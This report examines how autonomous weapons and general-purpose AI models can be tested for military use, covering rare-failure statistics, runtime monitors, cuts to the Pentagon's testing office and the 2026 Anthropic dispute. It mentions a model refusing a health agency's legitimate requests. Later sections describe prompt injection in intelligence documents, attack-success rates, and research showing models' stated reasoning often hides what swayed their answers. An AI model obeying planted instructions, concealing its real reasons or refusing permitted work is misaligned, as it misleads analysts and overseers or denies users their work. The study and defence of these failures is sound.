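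In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) measured trust within teams of soldiers who operated armed robotic vehicles in live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. But trust scores are a weak guide to behaviour. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no significant correlation between people's trust in automation and their reliance on it. Commanders would get much more useful evidence from an exercise in which researchers secretly inserted a few false targets and recorded which displays helped crews hold their fire.

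## How can anyone show that a system meets the requirements?

Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against a capable enemy, and most of that confidence has to come from test and evaluation. Testing can show fairly well how a weapon performs in common conditions. It provides much weaker evidence about rare failures, because a test range cannot stage enough encounters to count them, and about anything that changes after the trials end.

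### From a written requirement to a fielded weapon

A hypothetical gun mounted on a supply truck shoots down small attack drones. It selects its own targets while a soldier in the cab supervises and can stop it. The directive exempts supervised defensive weapons like this one from senior review, but the directive's testing section still applies, no matter how the army buys the gun.

A tester can check a requirement only if it states the conditions and the result, such as "With satellite navigation jammed, the gun shall stop at least 90 of 100 attacking drones." "The gun shall be robust against jamming" doesn't specify a result to measure. The Department of Defense makes its research and engineering chief responsible for "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that are not AI. Testers have to confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the test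 is easier to pass if those requirements are weak.

Testers should therefore be involved before anyone signs a contract. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101*, tells testers to seek contract terms that give them access to the developer's training data and trained models. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including earlier involvement of testers and continuing input from users. GAO reported that the department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

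Simulation lets engineers send thousands of virtual drones at the gun and explore dangerous failures safely. Testers first have to check how faithfully the simulation represents the weapon and its surroundings. The manual also recommends fuzz testing, which feeds a program random and unexpected inputs, and combinatorial testing, which covers interactions between conditions. If ten conditions, such as light, wind and drone type, each have three settings, there are 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings. Those trials may expose a bad interaction, such as rain with a low sun. Testers cannot use them to estimate how often the gun will fail, because each pair may occur only once or twice.

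In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while there is still time to fix them. They test the recognition model alone, then inside the gun, where it may behave differently because engineers often compress a model to fit a small computer. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidance on this stage includes the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* and a separate guidebook on autonomous systems.

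The manual divides a model's data into four sets:

| Data set | Who has it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, with access for testers | Build the model |
| Validation | Developers, with access for testers | Tune the model |
| Test | Developers and testers | Check the finished model's abilities and limits |
| Independent test | Testers only | Estimate performance in service, including on unfamiliar or faulty inputs |

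Withholding the independent test set from developers stops them from tuning the model to it. Testers also have to consider how much this set differs from the training data and how closely it matches the place where the system will be used. If every training picture shows a drone against blue sky, the test set needs pictures of drones in front of trees.

In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the gun on a realistic mission against people playing the enemy. The manual requires testers to evaluate the soldiers and the machine together. Live-fire testing, which examines how well a weapon survives attack and how much damage it does, must include poisoned data and attempts to evade or copy the model. CNAS (2025) explains that operational testing is necessary because technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. CNAS also argues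 that test safety rules should reflect the different risk to life when nobody is aboard. That could allow more trials, but people near the machine still need protection. During the Navy's 2025 trials, for example, a captain was thrown from his boat.

Once a system is fielded, the manual calls for timely detection of data drift, a change in the inputs a model receives. It also calls for testers to support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or safer mode if performance deteriorates. The incident repository in the Senate's draft law would give the people doing this monitoring more cases to learn from.

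After each software change, the directive requires testers to confirm that critical safety features still work and to identify any new "operating states", such as a mode for firing while the truck is moving. Testers also look at how the weapon moves from one state to another. Suppose that only the soldier's switch could put the gun into automatic mode, and an update lets a radar warning do it too. The modes are the same, but the gun can now enter automatic mode without the soldier's action. Under the directive, a change of this kind may require a new operational test of the whole system.

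### Counting rare failures

Suppose that the gun has a probability p of firing at a friendly drone each time it meets one. If the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The last column below assumes ten live trials every working day.

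| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 3 days |
| 300 | About 1% | 6 weeks |
| 3,000 | About 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 14 months |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | Over 11 years |

The 1 percent figure is an upper limit, so a gun that completes 300 trials without a mistake may have a much lower error rate. It may still be too dangerous to use. A gun that fires at one in 1,000 friendly drones has a 74 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a mistake. If convoys then met friendly drones 50,000 times a year, it would fire in about 50 of those encounters.

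A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the estimated failure rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. Testers would need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 percent. Programme managers who are short of time therefore have a strong reason to argue that the failed trial should not count.

Carmakers have the same problem. Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. Cars can at least accumulate those miles on the roads where they will operate. In the earlier example of a crowded sky, even an error rate of 1 in 40,000 produced one false alarm, and confirming that rate would take about 120,000 encounters with friendly aircraft without a false alarm.

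Large counts can also be misleading. A camera taking 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but they may all show the same drone in the same light, which for this calculation is closer to one trial than to 30,000. Simulation can run 30,000 separate encounters overnight, but the bound then applies only to the simulated world. If the programmers left out glare from a wet road, the runs can't show that glare blinds the gun's sensors.

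### When the enemy adapts and the software changes

The rule of three assumes that the mix of conditions in the trials matches the mix in use, but an enemy has good reason to change that mix. Suppose the 300 trials cover 20 conditions, with 15 trials in each. Even if none of the 15 trials in a condition fails, the failure rate in that condition could still be as high as 18 percent. An attacker who finds the weakest condition can use it every time, and the convoy then faces the failure rate for that condition, which may be far above the 1 percent ceiling for the average.

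Testing each condition 300 times would take 6,000 trials, and the enemy could still try a condition that nobody had listed. Testers should therefore also report how long a red team needed to defeat the gun, what equipment it used, and how much inside knowledge it had. If three people with a paint sprayer did it in two days, a commander can estimate how much effort an attack would take, which a failure rate does not measure.

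Updating the software to counter a new enemy trick changes the system that the testers measured. The manual warns that training a model repeatedly on the same inputs can produce different models. Strictly, then, earlier trials do not count as evidence for a retrained model. They still count for any parts that engineers can show the update did not change, which is a good reason to keep a rule such as "never fire towards the cab" outside the learned model.

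Repeated attempts at the test weaken the evidence further. A version with a true failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a developer submits 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. Withholding the test data reduces deliberate tailoring, but a version can still pass by chance. Testers should therefore report how many versions failed before one passed. It also helps to enlarge the independent data set over time, an option the manual lists, provided the new cases come from recent use.

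### Measuring transparency

A developer can show that a display contains a status line or a list of reasons, but that doesn't establish that anyone understands the machine better. The Department of Defense asks testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it normally performs well. They also have to evaluate whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. For the gun, these measurements might look like this:

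| Ability | What testers do | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Pause the exercise, blank the screen and ask what the gun will do next | Guessing scores well if the gun usually does the same thing |
| Notice a fault | Secretly disable a sensor or feed the display old data | Soldiers expect faults during a test |
| Reject bad advice | Mix wrong classifications with correct ones | One combined score can hide missed errors |
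| Take over in time | Create a case in which the soldier must stop the gun | An average hides the slowest reactions |

If the gun holds fire in 95 percent of encounters, a soldier asked to predict its next action will score 95 percent by always answering "hold", even without understanding the gun. Testers need to pause the exercise more often just before the gun does something unusual, and to compare the soldier's score with the score from always answering "hold".

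The experiments on supply vehicles by Tatasciore and colleagues show why correct and incorrect advice need separate counts. A standard measure of how well people tell them apart is

d′ = z(share of incorrect advice rejected) − z(share of correct advice rejected),

where z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. With the fuller display in the 2024 experiment, the first share rose only from 72 to 73 percent, while the second fell from 15 to 9 percent. Calculated from those averages, d′ rises from about 1.6 to 2.0. That is a real improvement, but nearly all of it comes from accepting good advice. A test of a weapon that reported only d′ could give a false impression that crews were catching many more mistakes.

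A requirement for reaction times should set the share of takeovers that must happen in time, rather than an average. If nine soldiers take over in 5 seconds and the tenth takes 20, the average is 6.5 seconds. That meets a 10-second limit, although one soldier in ten took twice that long.

The manual also lists the "existence of confidence" between user and system. That is a weak measure on its own, as the reports of trust in the Army's RoboLeader experiments showed.

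### An illustrative pass mark

The following requirement for the gun is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented.

> Forty-six trained crews, none of which has seen the scenario, each escort a convoy under simulated drone attack. At an unannounced moment, the gun classifies a friendly drone as hostile because the drone's identification signal has failed. The display shows that the signal has stopped, and the crew has the drone's planned route. The crew must stop the gun within 10 seconds, before it fires. The system passes if at most one crew fails and the crews let the gun engage at least 95 percent of the real attackers.

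The second condition prevents crews from passing by switching the gun off. The number of crews comes from a calculation like the one for rare failures. If only 90 percent of all crews could stop the gun in time, the chance of seeing no more than one failure among 46 would be

0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 4.8 percent.

Passing therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that more than 90 percent of comparable crews would succeed. To be likely to pass, the manufacturer would need a success rate well above 90 percent. A display that let 95 percent of crews succeed would pass only about a third of the time, and one that let 98 percent succeed would pass about three quarters of the time.

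Forty-six crews is a lot to gather for one type of fault. Testing 10 crews several times each would be cheaper, but a crew that has already caught one planted fault will be looking for the next, and repeated runs by the same people provide less evidence about how other crews would perform. The expense of testing many crews may be why it's tempting to send a questionnaire instead.

### Assurance cases

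Since no single test can settle the matter, engineers combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument like the safety case that UL 4600 asks of developers of automated cars. For the gun, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe to travel with supply convoys in a stated region for six months. Below it would come narrower claims, each with its evidence and assumptions:

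| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The gun rarely classifies a friendly drone as hostile | Simulation and 3,000 live encounters | Friendly drones send a working identification signal |
| The crew can stop it in time | The trial with 46 crews | Soldiers in service have had the same training |
| It can't fire towards the cab | Mathematical proof and checks of the software | The barrel's position sensor is accurate |

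The last column may be the most useful part for a commander. If identification signals start failing, the first claim no longer holds, and the commander can see that the gun needs tighter restrictions. Aboard USS Gettysburg, crew members knew for weeks that the identification equipment was faulty, but nobody had worked out how that affected the case for relying on the ship's defences.

An assurance case can also make an unsafe system look safe. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had failed to identify the danger and had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open". He partly blamed a widespread assumption that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

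The people who write an assurance case usually want approval, so they tend to look for evidence that supports it. Independent reviewers can reduce that bias if they have the time and authority to challenge the argument. Even a sound case does not reduce the uncertainty in the underlying evidence, because 300 trials provide weaker support for a claim than 30,000 would, however well the case organizes them.

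### Monitors that run during use

Engineers can also limit the harm from failures that the tests missed. A runtime monitor is a program, usually much simpler than the system it monitors, that checks the system's behaviour during use and switches to a safe alternative when the system approaches a limit. Auto GCAS does this on the F-16, where it monitors the pilot's flying. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by computer scientist Lui Sha, describes the general approach.

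A monitor on the gun could block any shot aimed within 10 degrees of the cab. Engineers can prove that such a simple rule works for every barrel angle if the angle sensor is accurate, but they can't prove that a neural network will recognise drones correctly in every case. Establishing that a drone is hostile is the most difficult problem, and no simple rule can do it. Blocking the shot is safe only if the drone is harmless.

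A monitor can greatly reduce the number of trials, at least on paper. The chance that the gun makes an error and the monitor misses it is

P(error) × P(monitor misses it, given an error).

Three hundred trials without an error would put the probability of an error below about 1 percent. If the monitor then caught 300 errors out of 300, the probability of it missing one would also be below about 1 percent. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10,000, so 600 trials would seem to establish what would otherwise take 30,000, though with somewhat less confidence because both bounds have to hold.

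Finding 300 errors is difficult when the gun made none in its trials. Testers would have to create them, and they would probably think of the same errors as the monitor's designers did. The result holds only if the created errors resemble the real ones.

Monitors for data drift can detect when the gun's camera is receiving pictures unlike those in its training data. This gives the army a useful warning that the old test results may no longer apply. But the monitors can't show whether the gun is making more mistakes, because nobody in the field labels each picture with the right answer.

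### The office that checks the tests

The armed services run most of their own operational tests. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 so that someone outside the services would check those tests. CBS News reported that a weapon cannot legally enter full production without the office's approval. Directive 3000.09 also gives the office much of the responsibility for autonomous weapons after they are fielded. The office sets standards for collecting data in service, and several of the directive's retesting duties apply "as directed by the DOT&E".

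In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He justified the order by saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he estimated the cuts would save $300 million a year.

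GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The staff have an interest in defending their office, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a defect because of the cuts. Their account of the workload is still credible, given the numbers:

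| | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Of these, in land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) | 173 (2025) |

These figures come from the appendix to GAO's report. Other counts of the original civilian staff range from 82 to 126. By January 2026 the office had about four programmes for each civilian post, up from three. The increase was smaller than the staff cuts alone would have caused, largely because the office had stopped overseeing 92 programmes. GAO says several factors contributed to the shorter list.

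Faster purchasing routes receive the least oversight. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which fields equipment sooner by skipping some of the usual steps, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff worried that the services could use such routes to avoid tests. An autonomous weapon bought this way must still meet the directive's testing rules, but probably no outsider will check that it does.

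The proposed budget would go further. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department, requests $112.4 million for the office's account, down from $336.1 million in 2026. Live-fire testing, which under the 2024 manual includes the tests against data poisoning and evasion, would fall from $108.1 million to $11 million. A separate line for test activities and analyses, worth $76.5 million in 2026, would disappear. Even these cuts would save only about $236 million compared with actual 2025 spending, less than Hegseth estimated.

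Critics deny that the office causes delay. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports that independent assessments have found that the office's testing does not unduly delay weapons or add to their cost. Former senior officials interviewed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding, but warned of losing independent oversight. In an August letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They pointed out that the 2026 defence act requires him to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. They also wrote that the department had not yet addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations from December.

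DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) presents the office's work as continuing normally and describes its evaluations as "timely, rigorous, and independent". By the end of July, however, the office had removed its annual reports from its public website, as *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also reported. The department told Responsible Statecraft that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". That danger is plausible, but the reports had been public for up to 25 years, and many were still available to anyone with the direct link. Authorised personnel can read them on a restricted network, but allied crews and outside engineers, who might notice a problem the programme had missed, have lost the easiest way to find them.

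In June 2026 the office was still analysing whether its staff matched its workload. Congress decides how much of the 2027 request to accept. POGO (2026), a group that campaigns for government oversight, reports that the House passed its version of the 2027 defence act in July by 216 votes to 212, while the Senate's version did not reach the floor. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House of Representatives, 2026), a December text that is not yet law, includes a section on the office's deputy directors, whose posts the reorganisation abolished, and on the availability of its annual reports.

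## Can general-purpose AI models meet these requirements?

Testers can count how often a gun fires at the wrong drone because the gun has one job. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, are harder to test this way because they can respond to almost any request. Military staffs use them to sort intelligence and draft plans. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its main suppliers, disagreed about whether such a model could safely control a weapon, and the dispute reached two federal courts.

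### From chatbots to targeting staffs

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a largely undisputed history of what came next. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security work. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million and made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models.

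Claude also analysed intelligence inside Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Spanish. Maven's image recognition, which picks out tanks, is a single-purpose classifier. The usual tests are harder to apply to a language model than to a classifier of this kind.

| | Single-purpose classifier | Large language model |
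|---|---|---|
| Input | Pictures from known types of sensor | Almost any text, and often images |
| Output | A label from a fixed list | Free text, which can vary each time |
| Scoring | Compare the label with the right answer | Often needs an expert to judge each answer |
| Updates | When its developers retrain it for the task | When the vendor releases a new general model |
| Who knows the training data | The programme's developers, and testers with access | Mostly the vendor |

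Grading the answers is often the slowest part of testing a model. A computer can put 3,000 planning questions to a model in hours, but if an officer needs 10 minutes to grade each answer, the grading takes 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. The vendor may release a new version in that time.

A general model can also fail by refusing to help. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Claude Gov's monitoring can only record risk scores, not block answers, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

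### What each side argued

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that the department had not taken up an offer of joint research to improve the systems. His claim concerns large general models, not the small vision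 programs that steer Ukrainian drones, and he called partially autonomous weapons like those drones vital.

Anthropic's statement about Claude's reliability deserves some weight, because the company knows how its models fail better than any customer does and was turning down work by making the statement. But it includes no error rates or test results, so a commander could not tell from it how unreliable Claude was, or for which of a weapon's functions.

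The department's case was mostly about control. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a 2 March memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

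If Michael's account is right, the arrangement would not have worked for a crew under attack. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". Rita Lin, the judge in California, found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

The two sides were partly answering different questions, because a use can be lawful even if the model performs it badly. Permitting "any lawful use" therefore doesn't establish whether Claude can tell a tank from a bus. The department could reply that its Directive 3000.09 addresses this, since it would still require testing and senior review of a weapon that used Claude. But those reviews depend on knowing how the model fails, and the vendor has much of that knowledge.

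### Two courts and one withdrawal

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The designations excluded Claude from sensitive military systems, including those that contractors build. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

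On 27 August Judge Lin set aside the designation under the older and narrower law. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the department had no articulable reason to expect sabotage. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's view that the law covers anyone who manipulates a product to deny its function, whatever the motive.

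Judge Lin found it undisputed that a model in the department's systems is static and that Anthropic cannot view its users' requests, alter it or shut it down. To change Claude, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. By the summer the government had largely stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might supply a subverted new version. The appeals court accepted that concern, writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

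People who use a model are right to worry about its next version, because retraining any vendor's model can accidentally introduce a new weakness. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Replacing Claude with another such model therefore ends a contract dispute but does not remove the unpredictability.

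The ruling could also make vendors less candid. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had not aimed the law at contractors who openly enforce limits the government dislikes. The majority answered that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. A company can still disclose a weakness and leave the decision to the military, but if it thinks a use is unsafe, it now has a strong commercial reason not to insist on a limit.

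The Pentagon stopped using Claude by early October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report citing the BBC, adds that officials had planned to stop by the end of August but found Claude built into several systems. The Pentagon has expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the case was still open in November. Neither court decided whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

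### Does the model give the same advice twice?

A language model writes one fragment of text at a time, choosing each by a kind of weighted lottery. If option i has the score s, its chance is

e^(s ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(s ÷ T) over all options,

where T, the "temperature", sets how random the choice is. Suppose that "wait" scores 2 and "strike" scores 1. At T = 1 the model answers "wait" 73 percent of the time, and at T = 0.5 it does so 88 percent of the time. Close to zero, it virtually always answers "wait".

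Lowering the temperature makes a model more repeatable but not more robust. If an officer rewords the question and "strike" becomes the highest-scoring answer, the model will answer "strike" every time. In 2024 Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models for free-form advice in a simulated military crisis. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than random sampling did.

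Later studies also found that models' advice depended on details of the setting. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B, on 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 and Gemini recommended escalation more than GPT-4o and Claude did. All seven showed some bias by country, often advising more restraint for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A staff that switched vendors could therefore receive more aggressive advice about the same crisis.

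In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games. The result most relevant to robustness is that GPT-5.2's behavior changed with deadlines. It was restrained and lost when a game had no fixed end, but it escalated sharply and won about three quarters of its games when it knew there was a deadline.

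Twenty-one games is a small sample, and playing a leader in a game built around escalation is different from advising a real leader. Vendors have also replaced all of these models, so the results can't be treated as error rates for current models. They do show that evaluators should test how often a model's recommendation changes when the wording, countries and deadline change but the facts stay the same.

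Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer is an easy but partial remedy for errors. If each answer were right 80 percent of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 94 percent of the time. But the five answers come from one model reading the same reports, so a false report that misleads it once will probably mislead it every time.

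### Instructions hidden in the data

An enemy may have written some of the material that a model used for intelligence analysis processes, such as captured documents and social media posts. Language models receive instructions and source material as one stream of text and do not reliably distinguish between them. An attacker can exploit this by planting text that the model treats as an instruction, a method called prompt injection. This might cause the model to omit a military unit from a summary that still reads well.

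When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test that the security company Gray Swan had developed.

| Model | Attack succeeds within 1 try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 34% | 63% |
| GPT-5.1 | 13% | 58% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 61% | 92% |

The ranking calls for some caution because Anthropic chose to publish a comparison that its own model won. The rise in success rates from left to right, as the number of tries grows, matters more to a military user, because an enemy can plant a hundred documents as easily as one. If each try against Claude had an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 tries would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. The actual figure was 63 percent, which suggests that the model resisted some kinds of attack however often the attacker tried.

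Defences added around a model have a poor record against determined attackers. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Limiting what the model can do is more dependable. If a model can read enemy documents but can't change a target list, an instruction hidden in a document could still make the model mislead an analyst, but couldn't make it alter the list directly.

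### Do a model's reasons reveal what drove its answer?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written reasoning can leave out what changed the answer. Soldiers who want to know how a system reached its conclusion may therefore get an incomplete explanation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25 percent of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Both models disclosed hints less often on harder questions.

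A colonel's remark that a truck looks like a missile launcher could influence a model in the same way as the professor's suggestion. The model may agree because of the remark, then write a page about wheels and camouflage without mentioning it. A long explanation is not evidence of honesty, since Claude's explanations were longer on average when it did not disclose what had influenced its answer.

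METR, a research group that evaluates AI, reached a more encouraging result later in 2025. When a hint was complicated enough that the model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model did a long calculation than of whether a simple hint swayed it. An investigator could learn a good deal from a stored record of how a model built a supply plan, but an analyst with two minutes to check whether the colonel's remark swayed the model would do better to delete the remark and ask again.

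### The rule against remote control

In June 2026, while the courts were still considering the dispute, the White House limited vendors' control in NSPM-11, its memorandum on AI in national security. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

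The sentence is ambiguous, and a strict reading would let a company modify a model with approval but never have the means to disable it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the accompanying fact sheet, applies the prior-approval condition to disabling and degrading as well. The memorandum also lets agencies meet the rule by contract, but a contract that forbids a company to switch off a model does not remove its ability to do so. Someone who needs the model during a battle would be safer with a copy on the military's own computers. According to the undisputed account in the California case, Claude Gov already worked that way.

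The rule makes a system more robust in one respect, since a company cannot withdraw a model mid-operation over a dispute or policy change. Stability also gives staff time to learn a model's weaknesses. The rule does little to help a model handle misleading documents or unfamiliar situations, and it could delay repairs. If a vendor finds that a phrase makes its model ignore warnings, the vendor has to wait for approval before fixing this, so the approving office needs a fast procedure for emergencies.

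It also offers no protection from the government's own decisions. In 2026, the president and the defense secretary ordered Claude's removal, so analysts had to switch to other models in a year when American forces fought Iran. Having several approved vendors would reduce the disruption if staff had practised with the alternatives.

Operators might not learn of an approved change. "Federal Government knowledge" could mean that one office in Washington knows, and the memorandum's public text does not require anyone to tell operators. The White House ordered a classified annex, which may require more. Directive 3000.09 requires retesting when a weapon's software changes, but it appears not to cover stand-alone targeting software.

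In a hypothetical case, a model gets 60 of 1,000 test questions wrong. Its replacement gets 50 wrong, so officials approve it. But the new version has corrected 40 of the old errors and made 30 new ones. Analysts who had learned which answers to doubt will waste time checking 40 that are now correct and will trust 30 that are now wrong. They therefore need a notice, before the switch, that lists the kinds of question on which the new version does worse.

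### Who can check the answer in time?

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions. The protection this gives depends on whether the person has enough time and evidence to catch a mistake.

| Use | What a person can check | Is there time? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence reports | The passages that the summary cites | Usually, though omissions are hard to spot |
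| Drafting a supply plan | Quantities, distances, fuel | Usually |
| Proposing targets for a later strike | The images, and the source and date of each entry | Only if there are enough analysts |
| Advising on an enemy's likely reaction | The assumptions, but not the prediction | Often, but nobody knows the right answer yet |
| Identifying an incoming missile | Very little | No |
| Choosing targets on a drone with no radio link | Nothing | No |

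In the first two rows, a model that makes frequent mistakes can still be useful because someone can correct them before they do harm, as long as the model saves more time than the checking takes. In the last two rows, safety depends entirely on the model's own reliability, and the published evidence on inconsistency and hidden instructions gives no basis for relying on a general-purpose model. Amodei's conclusion about fully autonomous weapons is consistent with that evidence, though his statement did not include it.

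Targeting can move from one group to the other without any change in the software. Suppose a model proposes 80 targets in an eight-hour shift, and properly checking each one against the original images and records takes 20 minutes. One analyst can check 24 of them. The other 56 go forward unexamined or after a glance, and automation bias makes an analyst who only glances at a proposal likely to agree with it. Checking all 80 takes four analysts. If a commander then doubles the number of proposals without adding staff, those four can properly check only 96 of the 160, although a person still approves every strike.

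Giving a model tools to act can also remove a human check on its errors. An officer can correct a faulty supply plan before sending it out. If the model sends the orders itself, the trucks may be on the road before anyone reads the plan. Requiring a person to approve each irreversible step would restore the check but lose some of the speed for which the staff adopted the model.

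## Is transparency needed if a system is reliable?

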